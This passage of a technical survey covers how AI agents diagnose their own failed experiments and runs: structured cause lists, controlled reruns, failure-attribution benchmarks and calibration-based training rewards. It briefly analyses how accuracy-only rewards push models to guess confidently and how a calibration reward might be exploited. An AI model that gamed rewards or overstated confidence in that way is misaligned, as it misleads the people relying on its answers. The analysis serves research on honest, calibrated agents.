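Arslan's auditor rarely found the right cause after reading a wrong suggestion. A scaffold might reduce this risk by making a model list several possible causes before it repairs anything. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* with SAGE, a scaffold for agents that carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. They built it on AutoResearchClaw, a scaffold that responds to a failed experiment with one free-form reflection, as Reflexion does.

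The cause of a failed experiment is often unclear. If a model's accuracy stops improving, the research idea may be wrong, the experiment may be unable to detect the effect, or the code may contain a bug. An agent that blames whatever is easiest to change may keep adjusting the settings of an experiment that could never work.

### How SAGE chooses a repair

SAGE first checks whether the experiment produced any measurements. If it didn't, SAGE tries to repair the code and makes no list of causes. Otherwise it goes through five steps:

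1. **Record the failure.** The record contains the research hypothesis, the experimental design, the results and a summary of the code. It also describes how the main metric changed over successive attempts. One of these figures is the decay, 1 − (last gain / first gain). If the first improvement was 10 points and the last was 1, the decay is 0.9, so progress has nearly stalled.
2. **List causes.** A model proposes three to five causes, each with evidence from the record and a possible fix. It labels each one a method fault (the core technique is unsound) or a design fault (the experiment tests the wrong thing). If every cause has the same label, or any cause lacks evidence, the model has to try again.
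3. **Criticize them.** A separate model call, with instructions to be skeptical, checks each cause against its evidence, corrects the label if necessary and gives the cause a severity from 0 to 1.
4. **Look up the repair.** A fixed rule, shown below, turns the label and severity of the top cause into an action.
5. **Protect valid results.** Another model call judges whether the experiment produced valid data. If it says yes with a confidence of at least 0.6, SAGE may revise the work but may not abandon the hypothesis.

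| Severity of the top cause | Method fault | Design fault |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Accept the result | Accept the result |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Make a local fix, such as a new setting | Make a local fix |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Keep the hypothesis, revise the method | Revise the metrics or comparisons |
| 0.8 and above | Abandon the hypothesis | Rebuild the experiment |

The last step is there because a weak or negative result may be correct. It had a large effect in the logged runs, changing 11 decisions from abandoning the hypothesis to revising the method.

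### A forecasting experiment

In one of the test topics, ML20, the agent had to compare classical methods for forecasting seasonal data. The first program measured nothing because it had no entry point, the part that starts the experiment. SAGE classified this as a code problem, repaired the entry point and ran the program again.

The second run produced numbers, but some were implausible. One measure, the MASE, divides a forecast's average error by the error of a simple forecast that repeats the value from the previous season. A reasonable method should score near 1, but the log contained scores of 23 and 49. This time SAGE listed several possible causes and settled on a mistake in the denominator. It labeled this a method fault and revised the method. The next run gave usable measurements for all five forecasting methods, although the finished paper still carried quality warnings.

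The list of causes therefore mattered only for the second diagnosis. The label was also odd, since a wrong denominator is a mistake in measurement or code. SAGE's list has no category for code that runs but computes the wrong thing, and no "something else" option. On two other topics, SAGE classified errors in combining results as method faults. The mislabeling probably did little harm here because revising the method includes rewriting the code.

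### The results

Ma and colleagues compared SAGE with a baseline, the same research scaffold using single reflection, on 12 topics in machine learning, statistics, quantum computing, biology and physics. SAGE obtained usable measurements on 11 topics and the baseline on 5. Excluding two topics where an infrastructure fault stopped the baseline, SAGE obtained them on 9 of 10 and the baseline on 5 of 10.

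With only ten topics, the gap of four could be due to chance. It means SAGE succeeded on at least four topics where the baseline failed. Even if the baseline never succeeded where SAGE failed, all four differences would favor the same system about one time in eight if the two systems were equally good.

Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the papers out of 10, using a rubric that gives credit for honestly reported gaps. SAGE's eight main papers averaged 6.75 and the baseline's six averaged 5.00, but the two sets did not cover all the same topics. The table shows the six topics on which the baseline wrote a paper.

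| Topic | SAGE | Single reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout variants (ML01) | 8 | 6 |
| Ensembles with noisy data (ML02) | 7 | 5 |
| Calibration for minority groups (ML18) | 8 | 5 |
| Regret in bandit problems (ML16) | 4 | 4 |
| Models of *E. coli* growth (B07) | 5 | 6 |
| Estimating treatment effects (S02) | No paper | 4 |

On the five topics where both have a score, SAGE averages 6.4 and the baseline 5.2. Three machine-learning PhDs who didn't know which system had written which paper also scored SAGE higher on the machine-learning topics, at 5.67 out of 10 to the baseline's 3.00. But Claude Opus 4.8, judging by the standards of a major conference, gave papers from both systems only 2 or 3.

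The baseline's two wins have little to do with diagnosis. On B07, SAGE measured a growth rate and stated it in the text, but a filter meant to remove invented numbers blanked it in the table. The judge penalized the contradiction, so the baseline won even though it had measured nothing and claimed no results. On S02, SAGE used up its repair attempts and wrote no paper, while the baseline wrote one with unsupported claims, which many readers would consider worse than no paper.

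### What produced the recoveries?

The baseline lacked the list of causes, the critic and the repair rule. After a failure, it could only refine the existing experiment, at most twice. SAGE could also revise the method, change the design or start again with a new hypothesis, and it often made more attempts. An agent with those options might have recovered just as often even if it had considered only one cause.

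Many of the failures were also plain coding errors. On five of the 12 topics, SAGE's first repair was to add a missing entry point. On four topics, not counting those with infrastructure faults, only SAGE produced a paper. The baseline's programs there had a syntax error, finished in 0.03 seconds with no results, printed their settings without measuring anything, or left out the models they were supposed to test. An agent seldom needs a differential diagnosis to fix a syntax error. Ma and colleagues credit the recoveries to the code repair and the structured diagnosis together.

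Nobody checked whether the diagnoses were correct. A topic counted as a success if the experiment produced at least one relevant measurement, which can happen after a wrong diagnosis. On ML02, SAGE abandoned its hypothesis after a run that produced no usable data and so gave no evidence against it. The topic still counted as a recovery, and the paper scored 7. The safeguard in the fifth step keeps SAGE from discarding a hypothesis that did poorly in a fair test, but it applies only when the data are valid, so SAGE may still discard a hypothesis it never managed to test.

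Ma and colleagues did remove parts of the diagnosis separately in an ablation, an experiment that disables one component at a time:

| Version | Lowest and highest paper score |
|---|---|
| Full SAGE | 5 to 8 |
| Without the separate critic | 5 to 7 |
| With only one candidate cause | 3 to 7 |
| With code repair only | 0 to 6 |

The ablation is the most direct evidence that listing several causes helped SAGE. But each range is based on only two papers, and the table doesn't show how many experiments each version recovered. The full system's range also doesn't match the earlier results, in which one paper scored 4 and one topic had no paper. The ablation suggests that listing several causes works better than listing one, but it can't show how much better.

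### The worst cause or the likeliest?

SAGE acts on the cause that its critic rates most severe. The critic considers the evidence, so it may give an unsupported cause a low score. But its scale describes only how bad a fault would be, from an acceptable gap to a fatal error, not how probable it is.

Ranking causes by severity can lead to a different repair than ranking them by probability. In the timeout example, the probabilities after the second timeout were 0.62 for the slow server, 0.21 for the faulty test and 0.06 for the edit. Suppose a critic rates the severity of these causes at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, with the edit highest because an unsound edit would mean starting the whole change again. A scaffold that ranks by probability would wait for the server, while one that ranks by severity would abandon the edit, even though the edit is probably fine.

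Severity still matters for must-not-miss diagnoses, but physicians usually test for a dangerous illness before they operate. A scaffold could similarly record the severity and probability of each possible cause, using severity to decide which causes to rule out, and probability and the effort of repair to decide which to fix.

The critic's scores were also coarse, clustering around 0.72 for design faults and between 0.95 and 1 for method and code faults. This made the repair rule stable, so moving its thresholds by 0.05 changed none of 26 decisions. But because nearly every method fault got the same score, the scores were little help in choosing between two of them.

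Some scaffolds for repairing code consider several possible causes instead of committing to one. *Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent* (2025) has a model name the three most likely causes of a bug and write a separate fix for each, so the order of the causes matters less. *kAgent* (2025), a scaffold for crashes in the Linux kernel, pairs each possible cause with a repair plan, scores the pairs and writes code for the best few. *FVDebug* (2025) looks for errors in circuit designs and keeps at least three competing explanations. If its confidence in an explanation stays below 0.2 after three rounds, it marks it as weak but still includes it in the final report.

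### Listing causes without new evidence

Listing several causes may not help if the model has no new evidence to choose among them. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* tests this on 100 mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults from online forums. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the diagnoses and also scored them from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the reported cause.

| Approach | Causes recorded | Score |
|---|---|---|
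| Answer at once | 4.3 | 67.3 |
| Weigh competing causes, then answer | 4.5 | 67.5 |
| Weigh causes and ask the user questions | not given | 72.8 |
| Explore a tree of possible explanations | 21.0 | 61.5 |
| Full investigation scaffold | 9.0 | 79.2 |

Weighing causes made no difference when the model had only the original description. The lists from the first two approaches often included a good answer, since choosing the best cause on each list would have raised both scores to about 81. The approach with the longest list scored worst, even though it also let the model ask questions. These results resemble those of the medical students who named accurate alternatives but seldom switched to them.

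The full scaffold keeps an explicit list of possible causes, looks for observations that would count against the leading one, asks the user about them and checks the final choice separately. Removing the search for contrary observations lowered the score by 5.2 points, and removing the follow-up questions lowered it by 4.2. Removing the numerical weights that track each cause's plausibility lowered it by only 0.7. The estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the full scaffold (72.7 to 83.7) overlaps widely with that for the simpler question-asking approach (66.8 to 79.8). The forum faults were in other people's machines, so the test didn't measure whether the scaffold helps an agent that caused the problem itself.

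### Several paths to a software bug

*SWE-Debate* (2025) has the largest reported effect in software repair. Its scaffold traces several paths along which a fault could have spread through a program. Agents rank these paths, choose one, then debate how to change the code. With DeepSeek-V3, the scaffold resolved 41.4% of 500 real software issues, compared with 31.4% without the multiple paths and 37.2% without the debate. Current models do far better on such issues, so only the differences are still of interest.

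The 10-point drop probably exaggerates the value of multiple paths. SWE-Debate extends an earlier scaffold, SWE-Search, which resolved 35.4% with the same model. Without multiple paths, SWE-Debate did worse than SWE-Search, perhaps because its later stages depend on having a good path. The full system scored 6 points higher than SWE-Search and 2.6 points higher than the best simpler agents using the same model.

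Examining a bug from different perspectives also seems to help. *Multi-Perspective Agentic Program Repair via Code Property Graphs and Temporal Execution Graphs* (2026) describes CT-Repair, which uses three agents with different perspectives and correctly repaired 245 of 395 bugs. Removing any one agent reduced this to between 215 and 231. That ablation doesn't separate the benefit of a second explanation from that of an extra attempt.

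### Giving each theory to a different agent

A single agent that lists three causes may still have based all of them on its first idea. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tried to prevent this in a scaffold for software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Several agents investigate each incident in separate sessions, using different methods such as building a fault tree or tracing which functions called which. Each agent must record evidence against its own hypothesis or state that it found none.

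If the person reporting an incident suggests a cause, the scaffold removes that suggestion from the shared description and gives it to only one agent, which looks for evidence for and against it. This is similar to Arslan's advice to keep observations and conclusions separate.

Seegers and colleagues compared the team with a single agent on 12 past incidents. Both used Claude Sonnet 5 and produced a ranked list of three hypotheses, so the comparison shows the effect of using separate investigators, not the effect of listing several causes.

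| | Team | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis named the right file | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| One of three hypotheses named the right file | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

The team's first hypothesis identified the right file as often as the single agent's three hypotheses combined. But Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that a two-case gap may be due to chance. One team investigation also costs about as much as nine runs of the single agent, and nobody tested whether those nine runs would work as well.

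In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and the reporter blamed its speed control. The single agent based all three of its hypotheses on this theory. On the team, an agent that had not seen the theory found that briefly exceeding a speed limit had switched off the truck's search for undrivable ground. In another incident, only the agent that had received the reporter's theory found the correct explanation, so discarding such theories could also cause agents to miss the correct explanation.

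The team ranked the correct explanation of the ramp incident third, because it ranks hypotheses higher when several agents reach them independently. Copies of one model may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among different experts. The ranking also depends on how well a hypothesis explains the evidence, but not on severity. Even so, the scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with the experts' ratings of correctness across all 36 hypotheses. The scores aren't comparable between incidents, which lowers the correlation. The experts also disagreed about what was correct, with one accepting an explanation in nine incidents and the other in four.

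Companies already offer similar methods to programmers. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a guide to its coding agent, suggests having five agents investigate different theories of a bug and try to disprove one another's. The guide's reason is that a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation, but it includes no measurements. Agent teams are experimental and off by default, and Anthropic estimates that they use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when their members plan before acting. Cursor's *Debug Mode* uses one agent, which writes several hypotheses, adds logging to the program and asks the user to reproduce the bug before it attempts a fix. Cursor advertises fixes of two or three lines instead of hundreds of lines of speculative code, but also gives no measurements.

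### When one reflection is enough

These drawbacks are hard to justify when the feedback already identifies the fault. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents write algorithms that break large optimization problems into smaller ones, and a judge explains why an attempt failed. After 119 failed first attempts, agents solved 94 on one retry with a single reflection and 67 on one retry without it. When the judge had rejected the agent's method, the next attempt used an acceptable one in 42 of 44 cases with reflection and 40 of 101 without it. The agents that reflected also received their previous program, which may explain part of the gain.

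Reflection did much less for GPT-6 Luna, whose programs mostly failed because the solutions they found weren't good enough. Feedback that a solution isn't good enough doesn't show what to change. Within three attempts, the model solved 75 of 81 problems with reflection and 76 without it.

When feedback is vague, repeated reflection can also elaborate on the same mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated environment. The agent had a recipe that required mixing and had already found the red paint it needed, but it decided that it was using the wrong name for a piece of paper. Over nine stored reflections, it tried 39 variants of the name and never tried to mix anything. A scaffold that required a second explanation after the first few failures might have led it back to the recipe.

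*DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests debugging in systems that run across many computers, found a similar pattern. Agents rarely revised their first hypothesis, and when they had chosen the wrong part of the code, they often kept studying it in more detail. In one case, the bug report emphasized how servers agree on a shared state, so agents searched only the folder for that function, but the fault was in a file just outside it. The paper recommends that a scaffold raise competing hypotheses when the current search lacks support and collect evidence for each one separately. It also notes that an agent often has no easy way to check whether a suspected piece of code is the cause.

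## Can an agent test the causes it has listed?

An agent often can't tell which of its listed causes is right by rereading the trajectory. For example, the trajectory may show that the agent edited a program and that the tests then timed out, but not whether they would have timed out without the edit.

An agent can use a controlled rerun to test whether an edit caused the failure. It runs the tests with and without the edit and keeps everything else the same, including the server, the data and the time limit.

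One run with the edit and one without it give only weak evidence that the edit caused a timeout. Suppose the edit is harmless and the server causes a timeout in half of all runs. A quarter of the time, the run with the edit will time out and the run without it will pass, just by chance. If the agent makes five runs of each kind, the chance that all five with the edit time out and all five without it pass is about 1 in 1,000. The agent should mix up the order of the runs, because if it finished all the runs of one kind first and the server recovered halfway through, the second kind would look better.

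### What counts as a decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this kind of comparison into a definition. Take a failed run and replace the action at step t with a correct one. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later steps adapt to the correction. If the task now succeeds, the mistake at step t was a decisive error. With Z = 1 for failure and Z = 0 for success:

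step t is decisive if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

In an invented example, an agent has to speed up a program that searches a data file, and its run times out. A developer goes back to each suspicious step and does five runs with the original action and five with a corrected one.

| Step | Original action | Successes with the original action | Successes with a corrected action |
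|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Assumes that the file is sorted | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | Writes a loop that never ends if the file is unsorted | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 8 | Reruns the tests without reading their output | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Step 8 is a mistake, but correcting it doesn't make the run succeed. Steps 3 and 6 are both decisive, and correcting either one raises the success rate by 80 percentage points. The rule picks step 3 only because it came first. The original action at step 3 also led to one success, since the agent sometimes notices later that the file is unsorted. A developer who saw a single corrected run succeed could not tell whether the correction or luck was responsible.

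### How well do models find the step by reading?

Zhang and colleagues also created Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It has 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that tried to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the records and marking the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The definition depends on what would happen after a correction, but the labels are based on the experts' reading of the records.

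GPT-4o then tried to find the same steps in three ways. It read the whole record at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly split the record in half and chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. The table gives its accuracy when it wasn't given the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Runs of up to 10 steps | Runs of 5 to 130 steps |
|---|---|---|
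| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole record at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the short runs, all three methods did worse than guessing. Averaged over both sets, with and without the answer, the best method found 14.2% of the steps. The model was much better at naming the responsible agent, getting it right 53.5% of the time with the best method, partly because there were fewer agents than steps to choose from. On the longest runs, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

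Scores have risen since then, but not to a level that a developer could rely on. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored many methods on the 126 short runs, and the best found 45.2% of the steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports 49.2% for a method called ErrorProbe with GPT-5 on part of the same set. GPT-5 simply reading step by step found only 24% on that part without the answer, and 7% and 18% on the two parts of TraceElephant, a newer benchmark.

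Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures and considered the label uncertain in 14. In seven of these, they found no clear error at the marked step. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts, each with its own mistakes. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and only 7% of the uncertain ones. The reviewers had compared the labels with models' answers, which may have made them more likely to doubt labels that didn't match. But the experts' own doubts also suggest a perfect score on this benchmark would mean little.

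Small models may also contain information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. For Qwen 7B, a probe found 47.6% of the faulty steps in one test set, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The probe had the advantage of training on labeled failures, so it may have learned where mistakes usually occur as well as how to recognize them.

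### Editing a step and running the task again

DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", treats each explanation as a hypothesis to test. It divides a failed run into trials, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carried it out. For each trial, a model names a suspected mistake and tries to correct it by editing either the plan or an instruction from the lead agent to another agent. DoVer then restores the saved state from just before that plan or instruction, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times to allow for chance.

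A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs but made little or no progress. If they made progress without succeeding, it is partly validated. The remaining cases are inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't follow the edit.

| Tasks | Trials tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
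|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench questions in Who&When | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA questions in Who&When | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA questions, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In one refuted case, the agents had to find a train's arrival time. The model's diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file, so the edit told the agent to open it. In the rerun, the agent opened the file and the task still failed, which showed that the diagnosis was wrong. The agent had already opened that file in the original run. A reader could have spotted this in the record, but the model that made the diagnosis had not.

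In one inconclusive case, DoVer told the browsing agent to go straight to a link at the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time and never got there. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for scrolling to the end and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved this task and two others that had been inconclusive. So an inconclusive test can still be useful if someone asks why the agents couldn't carry it out.

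The reruns succeeded about 18% of the time on the two Who&When sets, 28% on the easier GAIA questions and 49% on a set of math problems. Two other methods, which had the model criticize its final answer and try again at the end of the run, fixed none of the 26 failed GAIA runs in Who&When. This suggests that going back to the suspected mistake works better, but it doesn't show that each edit worked for the reason given.

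The main experiments lack the most useful control, which would be rerunning the task from the same point without an edit. If unedited reruns succeeded one time in five, a useless edit would pass the two-out-of-three test about 10% of the time. That would be a large part of the 15% or 16% validated on the harder questions. A refutation is also uncertain, because the model may have found the right mistake but written a poor correction.

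### Planting a fault

Researchers can also study causes by introducing faults deliberately. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a program that inserts a fault at a chosen step in a successful run. If the run then fails, the program records that step as the decisive error. The program also corrects steps in failed runs to find which correction changes the result. These two methods produced more than 2,000 pairs of a failed run and its faulty step, drawn from six agent frameworks and six datasets. The researchers used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model to locate errors.

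Researchers know where they planted a fault, which is a major advantage over the Who&When labels. But a run that succeeded once might have failed the second time even without the planted fault, so this method also needs unaltered reruns. Planted faults may also be easier to recognize than natural ones. When Zhao and colleagues altered the links between steps in recorded runs, a simple rule could find every altered link because the alteration broke a pattern that all normal runs followed. A method could score perfectly on such a test without understanding failures, so they treated the results as a diagnostic exercise and not as evidence of skill.

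*AgentCheck* (2026) plants faults in the replies an agent receives from its tools. Five agent configurations passed most tests in which a tool failed to run properly, averaging 8.6 to 10 out of 10 for each type of fault. They passed only about half of the tests in which the tool returned poor data. An agent that receives plausible but wrong data may not realize it has anything to diagnose.

### Does the same error come back in a new task?

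An edit that fixes one run is weak evidence about the agent's general habits. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests an explanation by building new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the rest. Suppose an agent analyzes a spreadsheet, computes the right total and stops without saving the report. The explanation might be that it tends to stop after the computation when it also has to deliver a file. A new task could require it to query a database and save the result in a different format. If it again stops before saving, the explanation gains support.

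ProbeAgent builds three sibling tasks for a new kind of failure and runs the same agent on them. A model then judges whether the same error occurred, which is a stricter test than whether the agent failed. If there are at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent's behavior. If the error recurs in none, ProbeAgent labels it task-specific.

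Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 agent configurations, each a model paired with a scaffold. Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached this test within the search budget.

| Result for the 119 explanations tested | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error recurred in no sibling | 48 | 40% |
| Error recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two thirds | 26 | 22% |
| Error recurred in at least two thirds | 20 | 17% |
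| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21% |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings described an error that never came back, which is a good reason not to turn every explanation of a failure into a lasting lesson for the agent. Those explanations could still be right about the original run. An error that the agent makes in one run out of ten would be absent from nine runs, three on each of three siblings, about 39% of the time.

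Recurrence also doesn't show that the suspected trigger causes the error, because all the sibling tasks contain that trigger. An agent that often forgets to save its work would fail them even if the trigger had no effect. Adding tasks without the trigger would show whether the error becomes less common.

New tests can also be faulty, just as a faulty test was one possible cause of the timeout. ProbeAgent checks that a reference solution passes each task and that doing nothing fails. In 1,451 rounds of building tasks, this check rejected 349 candidates. A separate agent, running on the same model that built the tasks, then reviewed the remaining candidates and rejected another 638, most often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. A manual audit of 20 tasks that passed both checks found one with a wrong expected answer and five others with an ambiguous output format.

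### Changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately

The food-delivery company Meituan uses a related approach for its customer-service agents. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the cause of each confirmed failure before deciding what to repair. Where feasible, it replays the conversation, changing the model, the written instructions or the tools one at a time. If the failure disappears only when a tool changes, for example, engineers repair the tool. If the instructions are wrong, their owners revise them, and only the model's errors become training material.

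This separation matters because training on the wrong cause can hide a fault. If a refund tool returns the wrong order status and the system attributes the failure to the model, the model may learn to discount the tool's output while the tool stays broken. When the replays can't isolate a cause, CARE keeps a "multi-cause or unknown" label.

Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that act together. In the timeout example, the agent could run all four combinations of the old or edited program on a slow or fast server. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

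| Explanation | Edited, slow server | Old, slow server | Edited, fast server | Old, fast server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit alone | Timeout | Pass | Timeout | Pass |
| The server alone | Timeout | Timeout | Pass | Pass |
| Both together | Timeout | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Either one is enough | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Pass |

In the last row, neither undoing the edit nor moving to a faster server helps on its own. An agent that tried each change separately would wrongly rule out both causes. It would find them only by making both changes at once.

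Over five rounds of repair and training, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97% for Meituan's own model, compared with 4.60% for the GPT-5.4 model it was meant to replace. These results cover the whole system, and the ablations compare ways of training the model, so neither shows how much the separate replays contributed. An outside model attributes failures to their causes, so the customer-service agent isn't diagnosing itself.

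### Better ways of reading

Some methods try to improve diagnosis without rerunning anything. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which converts a trajectory into a graph of reasoning steps and actions. AgentScope checks the graph separately for ten kinds of failure, such as an action that contradicts the agent's stated reasoning. It keeps all suspected failures until the end, then selects the one that best explains the outcome.

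The table compares its accuracy in finding the faulty step with that of the better of two plain reading methods. The models didn't have the right answer to the original task.

| Model and test set | Plain reading | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short Who&When runs | 17% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, longer Who&When runs | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1, short Who&When runs | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1, longer Who&When runs | 24% | 22% |
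| GPT-5.1, AgentErrata | 3% | 31% |

The structure helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5.1 on Who&When. Bi and colleagues point out that Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the one that most affected the outcome. Bi and colleagues created AgentErrata by planting faults from the same ten categories that AgentScope checks for, which makes the large gain on that benchmark less impressive.

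In cloud systems, reruns can be too risky. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) therefore avoid interventions in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* and instead follow the dependencies between services. Their scaffold has a model examine one service at a time and label it as the origin of the fault, a symptom, healthy or undecided. When a label changes, the model reconsiders the neighboring services. This is a form of belief propagation, a method for passing updated judgments through a network.

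In one example, a surge of traffic that began several services upstream causes a database to run out of memory. An agent that stops at the database would mistake it for the origin, restart it, and leave the surge in place. Given information about the other services, the model relabels the database as a symptom.

On average, this scaffold scored seven times as high as ordinary agents that alternate between reasoning and tool calls, when scored on diagnoses that most repeated runs agreed on. Consistency matters here because even the best ordinary agent was right in every run in only 51% of scenarios. But the scaffold can't distinguish two causes that would leave the same evidence in the logs, so it can only narrow the list until someone finds a safe test.

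Reading and running can also be combined. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, which checks each part of a failed workflow against rules for how that part should behave. It uses the violations to choose a likely cause and possible repairs, discards repairs that would break other parts, and runs the rest. FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of the failures, at least 11.9 percentage points more than any other method tested.

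### When a rerun is unsafe, expensive or misleading

A rerun is a poor test if the original action sent an email, charged a customer or deleted a file. The agent can sometimes work in a copy of the system, or replay its tools' stored replies instead of calling them again. Stored replies are safe, but they only cover the calls the agent made the first time, so there is no reply to replay if a corrected agent makes a different call.

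DoVer also needs the scaffold to save its state at every step, and adding this took considerable engineering work even in the two frameworks tested. The compute for reruns adds up as well. On the GAIA questions in Who&When, DoVer tested about four trials per failure and ran each three times, for a total of roughly 12 partial reruns. In ProbeAgent's replay tests, a single run averaged between 112,000 and 3.49 million input tokens, depending on the configuration. An agent should therefore reserve reruns for causes that call for different repairs, and start with the test that has the highest expected information gain for the compute it uses.

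A repair can work for the wrong reason, and this is the hardest problem to notice. Some of SAGE's repairs may have worked this way. DoVer's edits could too, because a more detailed instruction may help the agents even if the old one was adequate.

Suppose the agent blames the timeout on a loop in its edit, undoes the whole edit and sees the tests pass. Undoing the edit may also have forced the system to rebuild the program and clear a damaged file. The agent can check by restoring the edit, which should bring the timeout back if the edit was responsible. It can then change only the loop. If the timeout remains, the fault is probably elsewhere in the edit.

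## Can training make a model keep several causes open?

A scaffold can require an agent to list several causes, but the model still determines which causes are listed and how much weight each gets. Much of that behavior comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward is usually for one correct answer, so it does little to train a model to keep considering a second cause.

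### What a reward for the right answer teaches

Under this reward, an answer scores 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Suppose a type of timeout comes from the agent's edit in 50% of cases, a slow server in 30% and a faulty test in 20%, and the model can't tell these cases apart. If it blames the edit every time, it scores 0.5 on average. If it names each cause as often as it occurs, it averages 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Training therefore pushes it toward blaming the edit every time, and the other two causes disappear from its answers. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that assigns probabilities to options, makes the general point that expected reward is largest when all the probability is on one option. The reward therefore trains the model's choice of answer but not its probabilities.

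An agent allowed only one guess should name the most likely cause. But the model gives the same answer whether that cause has a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

The reward also encourages guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that admits when it is unsure with one that always guesses. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on the rest is right one time in four. If only right answers earn points and wrong ones lose none, the honest model scores 60 and the guesser scores 70 but also makes 30 false statements. Most benchmarks score answers this way, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train the guesser.

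### Scoring a stated probability

To reward a model for honesty about uncertainty, developers need a way to score the probabilities it states. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that states 0.9 gets a score of 0.01 if the claim was right and 0.81 if it was wrong.

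If the claim is right with probability p, the expected score is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the model does best by stating q = p. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. The trainer needs only the outcome of each case, not p, because over many cases honest probabilities produce the lowest average score.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration across a whole set of answers. It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

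ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

If an agent states 0.9 confidence in each of 100 diagnoses and 60 are right, its ECE is 0.3. If it states 0.6 for all of them, its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 40 wrong ones. The Brier score penalizes this. It is 0.24 for this agent and 0 for one that states 1 for every right diagnosis and 0 for every wrong one.

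### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer y and a confidence q, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = correct(y) − (q − correct(y))²

Here correct(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One might worry that a model could exploit this by giving an answer it knows is wrong with a confidence of 0, which avoids any Brier penalty. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay:

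expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

A model that honestly reports the probability p that its answer is correct earns p² on average, so it does best by choosing the most probable answer. In the timeout example, blaming the edit with a confidence of 0.5 earns 0.25 on average, blaming the server with 0.3 earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. Blaming the edit with a confidence of 1 also earns 0 on average, because the reward now penalizes overconfidence.

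Some proper scoring rules fail here. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalty. Under it, an honest answer at 0.5 confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from many of the questions. The last column of the table averages results on six other datasets.

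| Training and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
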